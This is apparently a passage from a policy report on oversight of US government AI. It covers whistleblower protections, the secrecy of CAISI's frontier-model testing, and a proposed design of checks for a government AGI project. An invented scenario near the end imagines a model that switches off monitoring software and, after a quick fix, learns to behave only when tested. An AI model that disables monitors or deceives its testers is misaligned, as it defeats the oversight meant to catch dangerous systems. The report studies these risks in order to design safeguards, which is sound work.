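Congress eventually got the complaint because Atkinson was willing to contradict his superiors. Trump dismissed him in April 2020, saying he had lost confidence in him. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which should prevent a repeat of the 2019 legal argument. But a complaint still goes through the director, who can delay it in other ways.

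In May 2025 an intelligence official filed a complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, but it did not reach the leaders of Congress until February 2026. The complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard of obstructing the complaint. Her office called it baseless and said that its unusually secret contents had made it hard to share. The inspector general's office had not found the complaint's allegation against her credible. Even if the complaint was baseless, Congress had to wait about nine months to judge it.

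Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton, the present director, also leads the Super Intelligence Force. A complaint that an intelligence agency had hidden a dangerous AI failure would go through his office before reaching Congress. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that he has publicly rejected calls to pause AI development. There is no evidence that he has held up any complaint, but an official deciding whether to report a failure may wonder how the president's chief AI coordinator would receive it.

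### The removal of inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Defense Department's, whose office would investigate false claims about military AI. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, partly because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

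A president may legitimately want different people in these jobs, and the offices kept operating under deputies and new appointees. But the judge's ruling left the notice rule with little force, because a president who breaks it may still get the result he wanted. An inspector general who expects to be dismissed over an unwelcome report has a reason to soften it. Insiders may also hesitate to give their names to an office whose next head could be closer to the people they are accusing.

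### Gaps for contractors

Private companies build most of the government's AI, so many of the people who would first notice a failure or a false report are not government employees. Contractors at intelligence agencies may use the urgent-concern route, and since 2018 the law has forbidden both the agencies and the companies to punish them for doing so. However, that law relies on the executive branch for enforcement and gives contractors no clear right to sue. A stronger law lets employees of defence contractors take their cases to court, but it excludes work for intelligence agencies.

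Snowden, a contractor's employee, said that the official channels would not have protected him in 2013, before the 2018 change. The government replied that he could have gone to an inspector general or to Congress, and charged him under the Espionage Act. A complaint would probably not have changed much, because the court and the intelligence committees already knew about the phone records. Snowden told the public, which no official channel would have allowed.

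In November 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14438, which made it harder for Congress to get information directly from federal contractors. Contractors must immediately notify the White House and the relevant agency of any request from Congress about their work with the executive branch. According to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026), they must also withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones. The same rules apply to subcontractors.

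The White House argues that members of Congress have harassed private companies to get around executive privilege. Presidents of both parties have used that privilege, and there are good reasons to keep some advice confidential. But Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful", and the courts may have to decide whether it is. Four days before Trump signed it, the White House counsel told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Democrats, who have promised wide-ranging investigations of government contracts, take control of both chambers in January 2027.

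If a committee asked an AI company whether its model had failed on a classified network, the White House would now hear of the question before the committee got an answer. The order concerns requests to companies and does not directly address employees who approach Congress themselves, but a company that could lose all its federal business has a reason to discourage them from doing so.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

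Employees who work on commercial AI have even less protection than government intelligence staff. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose argument against secret AI development appears earlier, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Federal laws for private-sector workers mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and releasing a dangerous model may not break any law.

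California's 2025 AI safety law includes whistleblower protections, but they cover safety warnings only when the risk is very large, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go further. Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In the text his office published, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national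 security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem was real.

The bill would protect employees who report to a supervisor, a regulator, a law-enforcement agency or any member of Congress, but it does not cover reports to the press. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back and double the lost pay, and no employment contract could remove these rights.

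The bill would probably do much less for people in secret government work. It protects only a "lawful act" and does not mention classified information, so a contractor who told an uncleared regulator about a failure on a secret network might break the secrecy laws and lose the bill's protection. The bill defines an employer as a person engaged in commerce, and American courts usually read "person" in a law as excluding the government. On that reading, an NSA employee would have to rely on the existing intelligence rules. A commercial AI company's engineer working on an NSA contract might still be covered for an unclassified report.

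The bill would also protect some reports of misreporting better than others. It would protect an engineer who reported that a company had ignored evidence that its model might help someone attack a power grid. Protection is less clear for an engineer who reported that managers had exaggerated a harmless model's abilities in order to win a contract. That report would qualify only if the engineer reasonably believed the exaggeration broke a federal law, such as the one against defrauding the government.

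Twenty-two groups have urged the Senate committee responsible for labour to advance the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

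The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over total military spending and possible action against Iran, neither of which concerns whistleblowers. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

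## The classified American review of frontier AI models

In this case private companies decide which AI models to build and the American government tests them, so this is not a government AI programme in the full sense. But officials decide what Congress, the public and allied countries learn from the tests. Since the spring of 2026, control of that information has been moving from a civilian science agency towards the White House and the NSA. The dispute is over what officials have withheld and how they chose what to withhold. Nobody has shown that an official falsified a result.

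### The civilian testing centre

The main testers work in a small office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but nearly everything described here happened while it was called CAISI.

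Companies give CAISI their models voluntarily, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

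The public has seen very few of the results. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025, apparently including two from July 2026, which leaves three by early May. NIST had also published joint British and American pre-release tests of models in late 2024. Together, these make roughly one public report for every eight evaluations. The true share may be lower, because the 40 may not include tests of Chinese models that anyone could download, which CAISI could run without an agreement.

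CAISI also has little funding and unstable leadership. It received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. In April the White House forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

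CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 a few days before the Commerce Department made the company suspend access to it in June. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on that decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. No one in government or at the companies has to act on what CAISI finds.

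### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave the security agencies a large part in testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required officials to set up two things within 60 days.

The order called for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. Officials also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", a term the order leaves undefined. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting several other officials.

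The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether its unfinished model was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government would choose those partners together so that, for example, operators of critical infrastructure could use the model to strengthen their defences before it became widely available. The order creates no mandatory licence.

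The order also directs the agencies in charge to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, reads this as letting the NSA's director decide when to share them. The wording is less clear, because it gives the director the decision only on which models are covered. The Treasury and the agency that protects civilian government networks are jointly responsible for the process. Still, the NSA will probably have the most say, since it knows much more than the Treasury about breaking into computers. The order doesn't require anyone to report the results to Congress, whereas the Pentagon's testing office must do so for major weapons.

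The NSA has its own interests in the review, because it wants to use the models as well as judge them. Suppose that during its 30 days it uses a company's model to find an unknown flaw in popular software. It could have the flaw repaired, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models, but the White House has not published them, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may exploit such a flaw for spying.

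The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, points out several gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in government systems would create a target for hackers. Another gap is that the order's classified tests cover cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its testers might not be covered.

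Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers, which do not require a company's consent, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply and lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor would have a strong reason to join a voluntary review.

### The deleted announcement and the order to stop publishing

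The first sign of a change came before the executive order. NIST's announcement of 5 May also described new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the following Monday the page had disappeared, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately explain why. The announcement had already been public for several days, so deleting it kept little secret, but it removed the official statement that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

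On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the executive order into effect. The report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that the White House had ordered the deletion in May. A spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and described the administration as united, but in the printed statement she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

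The Journal's sources described a contest over who would control testing. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to protect CAISI. Another camp, including the investor David Sacks, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the release of new models. People who lose such an argument have a reason to talk to reporters, but later events fit the sources' account fairly well.

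Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

### What the centre went on publishing

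CAISI did not stop publishing altogether in June. On 17 July NIST released its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which concerns a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to this summary, the centre completed its assessment on 8 July, and the full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), has that date on its cover. But the report also gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone updated it after the cover date. Both dates are at least four weeks after the Journal reported the instruction to stop.

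Six days after the GLM-5.2 release, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of another Chinese model. NIST updated it on 12 August.

The GLM-5.2 report shows what independent testing can add. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. It then tried the model on harder and less familiar tests.

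| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public coding problems) | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
| PortBench (CAISI's unpublished coding problems) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| ExploitBench (attacks on part of a web browser) | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |

GLM-5.2 looks almost as good as GPT-5.5 on the public coding problems, but scores little more than half as much on the unpublished ones. Its training data may have included the public problems. CAISI could keep its own questions secret and still publish the result.

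The table also gives the public some information about American models. CAISI tested them with some of their safeguards switched off, and published how well Mythos Preview could attack software even though Anthropic had offered the model only to selected partners. Officials evidently considered a cyber score safe enough to release in a report about a Chinese competitor.

In the Kimi K3 study, testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. The study accurately described Kimi K3 as performing "significantly below" them, but Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who ran it 20 times would have about an 88% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the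 rate, and the simulated network had no defenders. Still, a reader who saw only the average would underestimate the danger. The study reported both the average and the completed attack.

So publication continued selectively, and both new reports were about Chinese models. There are innocent explanations for this. GLM-5.2 was already public and Kimi K3 soon would be, so no confidentiality agreement with a developer prevented publication. Chinese developers also publish less about their own safety tests, as the Just Security article argues, so a government report on their models adds more to what the public knows. American companies publish useful documents about their models, but the people who write them work for the company selling the model.

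Even if officials had no political motive, the choice could give people too favourable an impression of the safety of American models. Readers of the government's reports would learn that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop attacks on software and that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent such attacks either, but they would have no equivalent government report on the newest American models.

CAISI's reports were sometimes late even before the White House intervened. The Just Security author saw the centre test the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not make up their minds. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* did not appear until 30 September. The Kimi K3 study, by contrast, was published a week after the model's release.

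The centre seems to have stopped publishing more completely after the August update. Congress began asking that month why the reports had ended, and in November the Associated Press said the centre no longer published its research. After the centre was renamed, its page on the NIST website still showed the July assessment of GLM-5.2 under news.

### A framework that only companies could read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was finished but would not describe it. The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies.

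The next day it went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the framework was withheld from the public for national security, to avoid outside criticism or for some other reason.

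The companies under review therefore knew the rules, but most of the people who might check the reviewers did not. Companies that had not been invited could not tell what they would have to do to join, and independent testers could not tell whether the government's procedure duplicated their work or left out something important.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms they had accepted, the legal authority and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It expressly excludes the classified tests and the threshold for a covered model.

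The complaint accuses the executive branch of deciding which models companies may release. That goes beyond the text of the June order, though it fairly describes what happened to Fable 5. The complaint's point about Congress is harder to answer. In July the administration had launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearing house through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The scheme depended on companies having legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September, and legislators had to decide whether to extend them without having seen the scheme's terms.

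The lawyers also contrasted the government's secrecy with what followed the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outside testers METR and Redwood Research published an analysis based on some 1,300 records of the agents' activity. Outsiders could learn from the incident and suggest better precautions, but they couldn't find out whether the government's review would test for the same kind of failure.

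By the time of the lawsuit, none of the four agencies had produced a record. Cairncross's office said it needed more than 20 days because it lacked the staff and money to search. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the office declined by letter to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and some internal advice as well as classified material, so they may still have grounds to withhold documents even though the framework is unclassified.

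### Testers who report to the White House

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior officials from the testing centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre when he reportedly told it to stop publishing. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

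An Associated Press report of 8 November, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. The head of NIST was by then also the centre's acting director. Some people thought a closer relationship with the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Critics feared that the White House could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry.

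Neither the critics nor the two former officials gave an example of an altered finding, but an informal arrangement would make one harder to discover. A formal superior's instruction to change a conclusion may leave a written record that an inspector general can find, but if a White House adviser suggests by telephone that a draft sounds alarmist, the scientist may soften it and the final report will contain no sign of the conversation. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned.

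Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from anonymous sources, some of them on one side of a quarrel inside the government. The deleted page, the July reports and the lawsuit are firmer evidence. Congress might learn more by questioning the companies, but Trump's November order on federal contractors requires many of them to tell the White House first.

### Which details would help an attacker

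The administration has given few detailed reasons for its secrecy. Officials want government systems secured before powerful models spread, and the June order also mentions protecting American inventions from theft. These are serious aims. If a test shows that a model can break into a particular hospital system, publishing that result before anyone has repaired the system would invite an attack.

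That argument covers some of the information and not the rest.

| Information | What an attacker could gain | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws that a model found | A ready-made target | Publish after repair |
| Wording that defeats a model's safeguards | Help from a model that should refuse | Keep secret at least until the developer fixes it |
| Test questions and answers | Little, but developers could train models on them | Keep secret |
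| Names of trusted partners | Places to try to steal a model | Publish the number and the selection criteria |
| The threshold, in general terms | Almost nothing | Publish |
| Procedures, deadlines and legal authority | Nothing | Publish |
| Summary findings | Usually little | Publish, after a delay if necessary |

The threshold is the most debatable item. A developer that knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it to avoid the review. But a company that takes part finds out anyway whether its model is covered, and could submit a slightly weaker version next time. A general description, such as "can break into a defended company network without human help", would show the public what worries the government without revealing how the test works.

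Summary findings can also be too specific. If a summary reported that a model broke into a copy of a particular government network nine times out of ten, a criminal who read it would know which network to attack. CAISI's own reports avoid this by using general comparisons. For instance, CAISI described GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of an American model released four months earlier. That comparison is useful to a legislator but hardly helps a hacker, who could download GLM-5.2 and try it.

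One objection to publishing findings is that rivals might learn that a new capability is possible and work harder to match it. This objection has some force for an unreleased model, whose existence may itself be secret, but much less once the company is selling the model and advertising what it can do.

The government's best argument is therefore that officials may need several weeks to repair systems before they tell everyone what a model can do. A fixed delay would give them that time, and a rule requiring a summary afterwards would stop the delay from becoming permanent. The official who refused to describe the framework in August didn't make this argument, and said only that the White House did not have to publish it. That is true, but it doesn't explain how publication would cause harm.

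### British testers as an outside check

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, tests many of the same models as CAISI and has an estimated six to eight times its budget. It has no legal power to demand access, so it relies on agreements with the companies. Transformer noted in July that in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but readers of the documents could see that a body outside both the companies and the American government had found faults in these models.

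In September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first and called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

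The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Astra test is compatible with the official's account if the Americans went first. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had Mythos 5.1, so its decision may have rested on more than the White House request. The head of the institute, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had not received the model. Because he could say openly that the institute had not tested it, nobody was left to assume that the institute had approved it.

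A short American head start is easy to defend, since the government has its own networks to protect. It becomes a problem when the second tester has to wait until the model is on sale, or never gets it. British scientists who tested a model a month later could still catch an error in the American results, but customers might already be relying on those results. The delay would also be hard to tell from a refusal if the White House never said how long its review would take.

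The White House reversed its position within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not list all the others and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

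The episode is mildly encouraging about outside checking. The institute kept some access throughout, told Parliament what it lacked and recovered its position through diplomacy. But a request from one White House office was enough to put that access in doubt, even though no law required the companies to comply. The British government also has to stay on good terms with Washington to keep getting the models, which might make it reluctant to publish a finding that would embarrass the White House. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", in an interview carried by NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

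## Designs for checks inside a government AGI project

If the government built AGI itself, the people running the project would control nearly everything that outsiders such as Britain's testers could see, so the checks would have to be part of the project from the start. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a detailed but unimplemented design for these checks, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea.

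### Three triggers and three recipients

Technical staff who work with a model will usually be the first to notice that it has become dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse would make them report to the project's leadership on three occasions:

- at fixed intervals, such as every quarter
- each time the project increases its "effective compute" by a set factor
- whenever a model shows a capability on a list that the project has drawn up in advance

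Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods. If a project doubles its chips and its methods become twice as efficient, its effective compute quadruples. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests after every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase. A project whose effective compute grew 16-fold would have to report four times under OpenAI's interval, twice under Anthropic's and once under Google DeepMind's.

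The reporting triggers cover one another's gaps. When reports are due on fixed dates, a missing report is easy to notice, but a lot could happen in a quarter. If AI made research 30 times faster, an example Hastings-Woodhouse uses elsewhere, three months would contain seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. Reports tied to computing use would keep up with that progress, but could miss an ability that a better harness unlocks without new training. A list of capabilities that trigger a report would catch that ability if someone had thought to include it.

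She wants the project to write down which capabilities must be reported and which tests detect them. President Biden's 2023 order on large training runs did not specify which tests companies had to run or which capabilities they had to report. She would also set the reporting thresholds well below the level at which work must stop, so that leaders have time to think.

Each report would go to the project's leadership (a supervisory board and selected officials in the executive branch), an internal audit team and a risk monitoring team. A manager who wanted to suppress a finding would therefore have to persuade several groups with different jobs.

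### Urgent warnings and slower disagreements

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC (Critical Information Communications), which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. A declassified CIA review that she cites found that in its first year CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. According to a 1979 document, any government official could write a message, but only the NSA could transmit it. An automated system delivered the message to every recipient at once and gave it priority over less urgent traffic. The State Department still holds exercises in which it tries to deliver a practice message within ten minutes.

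In her version, contractors could write messages too, and the NSA would deliver them to the president and the relevant teams simultaneously. Simultaneous delivery probably matters more for honesty than speed does. If a warning passes through five managers, each can soften it slightly before it reaches the president, whereas a CRITIC message would show everyone the original. However, the NSA wants to use such models itself and could still hold a message back.

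For less urgent worries, such as a team that keeps skipping a safety test, she proposes a dissent channel, a formal way for staff to challenge a decision. Several agencies have one, but some only require leaders to receive the complaint. She prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure, which is meant to settle the dispute. Three people review the case, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the employee's chain of command.

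In the AGI project, members of the audit team could sit on the panel that hears employees' complaints, and an employee who lost could appeal. A surrogate could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous. Fear of retaliation has often discouraged people from using existing channels, so the proposal would also extend whistleblower law to cover this one. A surrogate would help less in a small team, because if only four people saw a test, their manager could probably guess who had complained. Having auditors on the panel is also a problem, because an employee who thought the auditors had accepted an inadequate fix would have to argue the point before auditors.

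### Who could stop the work

In one design, any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run. The order would go through a single contact, a senior colleague who would serve for a limited period and stay away from the model during that time, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory may pull to stop the production line.

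The first halt to training would be short. Within about an hour, the person who asked for it might have to justify it in writing to the audit and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it a few hours later, and the board would decide whether training could resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same contact, because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks.

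The project would also stop at planned checkpoints. She suggests placing them before and after the main training run, before staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each one the technical teams would present a safety case, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved, which would put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead.

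Congress would create the board by law. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the membership rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but may reject them, whereas the law would require the AGI project to follow its board's decisions. Scientists had even less power over the Manhattan Project. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members, and the committee did not have to follow their advice.

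The audit team would check that staff followed the rules and look for ways the safety methods might fail. The risk team would only estimate the danger. A 1983 report by the National Research Council, mainly about hazardous chemicals, warned that people who both estimate a risk and decide what to do about it may distort the estimate. It did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate the two groups but have them meet regularly, perhaps every week.

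### A bad result two weeks before a vote

Suppose that the project's list includes the ability to switch off monitoring software. Staff must report any model that does this in at least 5 of 100 trials, and work must stop at 20. On a Monday, a model does it 7 times. In two weeks a congressional committee will vote on the project's money for next year. (If the model had instead become much better at designing drugs, the committee would probably have heard by the afternoon.)

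The head of the test team is the first person who could play down the result, by calling it a fluke and repeating the test. If the model's true rate is 7%, a single repeat has about a 16% chance of coming in below 5%. With four repeats, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will, and someone could then hide the finding by reporting only the lowest score, without falsifying anything. Naming the test in advance would not be enough to prevent this. The rules would also have to say that the first result counts, and the auditors would need to receive every run automatically.

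A more senior manager could accept the result but hold it for the quarterly report, due a month after the budget vote. The list of capabilities is meant to prevent this delay by requiring a separate report when a system crosses a threshold. The tester could also write an emergency message without the manager's permission, though that would take some courage just before the vote.

Because 7 is below 20, no rule requires a pause. A worried tester could still ask the contact to halt the training run. The contact, a senior colleague who may also be thinking about the budget, could stall by asking for more evidence. Stalling would be harder if the contact had no power to refuse and the auditors received a copy of every request.

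The most tempting response may be a quick fix in which engineers train the model on the test it failed. By the second Monday, it might switch off the monitor only once in 100 trials, and managers could sincerely say they had found and fixed a problem. But Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can reinforce bad behaviour and lead to deception, so the better score might mean only that the model had learned to behave during that test. To find out, the audit team would need tests the engineers had never seen.

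Meanwhile, the risk team has to turn the finding into a probability. If it raised its estimate of losing control of the model from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, an official could press it to report a range or wait for more data. The team would have no decision of its own to defend, which should help it resist. But Hastings-Woodhouse admits there is no well-established method for such forecasts, so nobody could easily show that a softened estimate was wrong. She suggests that the team might use the project's own models to help with forecasting if the board agreed. It would be unwise to use the model whose risk the team is estimating.

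The board should know about the result by the end of the first day. The model needs a supermajority of the board to pass its next checkpoint, so it could not proceed if the board did nothing. If a board of five required four votes, two members could block it. But the board's main powers concern training and use, so it could stop the model without informing Congress.

On the day of the vote, an official could truthfully tell the committee that the project had filed all its reports on time and that no model had reached the level that requires a pause. The committee would have a false impression of the project's safety even though the staff had followed the design perfectly.

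### What would reach Congress

The design's main weakness is that everyone who receives the reports works inside the project or the executive branch. The board is a partial exception, because the Senate would confirm its members and Congress would define its powers. But senators would have no automatic right to see the information the board sees.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping Congress informed mainly through inspectors general. If the project were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general might cover it. She would prefer a special inspector general with technical staff, like the one Congress created to oversee spending on rebuilding Afghanistan. The Secretary of Defense must send Congress the Defense Department inspector general's findings twice a year, and a version without sensitive material must become public within 60 days. A finding made just after one report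 closed could therefore take more than six months to reach legislators.

Existing law also provides a faster route. An inspector general who finds a particularly serious problem can report it to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. Such a report could have reached the committee before its vote, but inspectors general rarely use the procedure.

A simple improvement would be to add a few members of Congress to the list of people who receive emergency messages. Covert operations provide a precedent, since the president may in extraordinary cases limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders. Those leaders could not publicly describe what they were told, but they could delay the budget vote.

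Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, if the board found a danger serious enough for a long pause, the United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally with verifiable evidence, and propose a treaty. The committee that paid for the project should probably receive that evidence no later than Chinese officials do.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes combining an agency's internal auditors with inspectors general, GAO and a central review body, because internal auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. The paper concerns the AI that ordinary agencies use, but GAO's auditors would be independent of the head of an AGI project too, who could not dismiss them. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants GAO to have a role, and points out that it examined the government's fast-moving programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. But she doubts that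 it has enough technical expertise to test an AGI project's safety methods. Its auditors would need help from specialists.

### Talking to the researchers

Overseers who rely on written reports learn only what the writers choose to include. Dozens of people in government and at AI companies complained to Gladstone AI that the companies' policy teams were filtering what officials learned. *America's Superintelligence Project*, Gladstone's report, recommends that overseers talk directly and constantly with the government project's researchers, and that the researchers have a duty to report problems.

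In the invented case, an overseer who spoke to the test team every day might have heard about the 7 trials on Monday afternoon. If testers also had a duty to report, staying silent would break the rules, so a tester who spoke up would look less disloyal. But the daily conversations depend on trust, and researchers may become guarded once they see their remarks quoted in a hearing.

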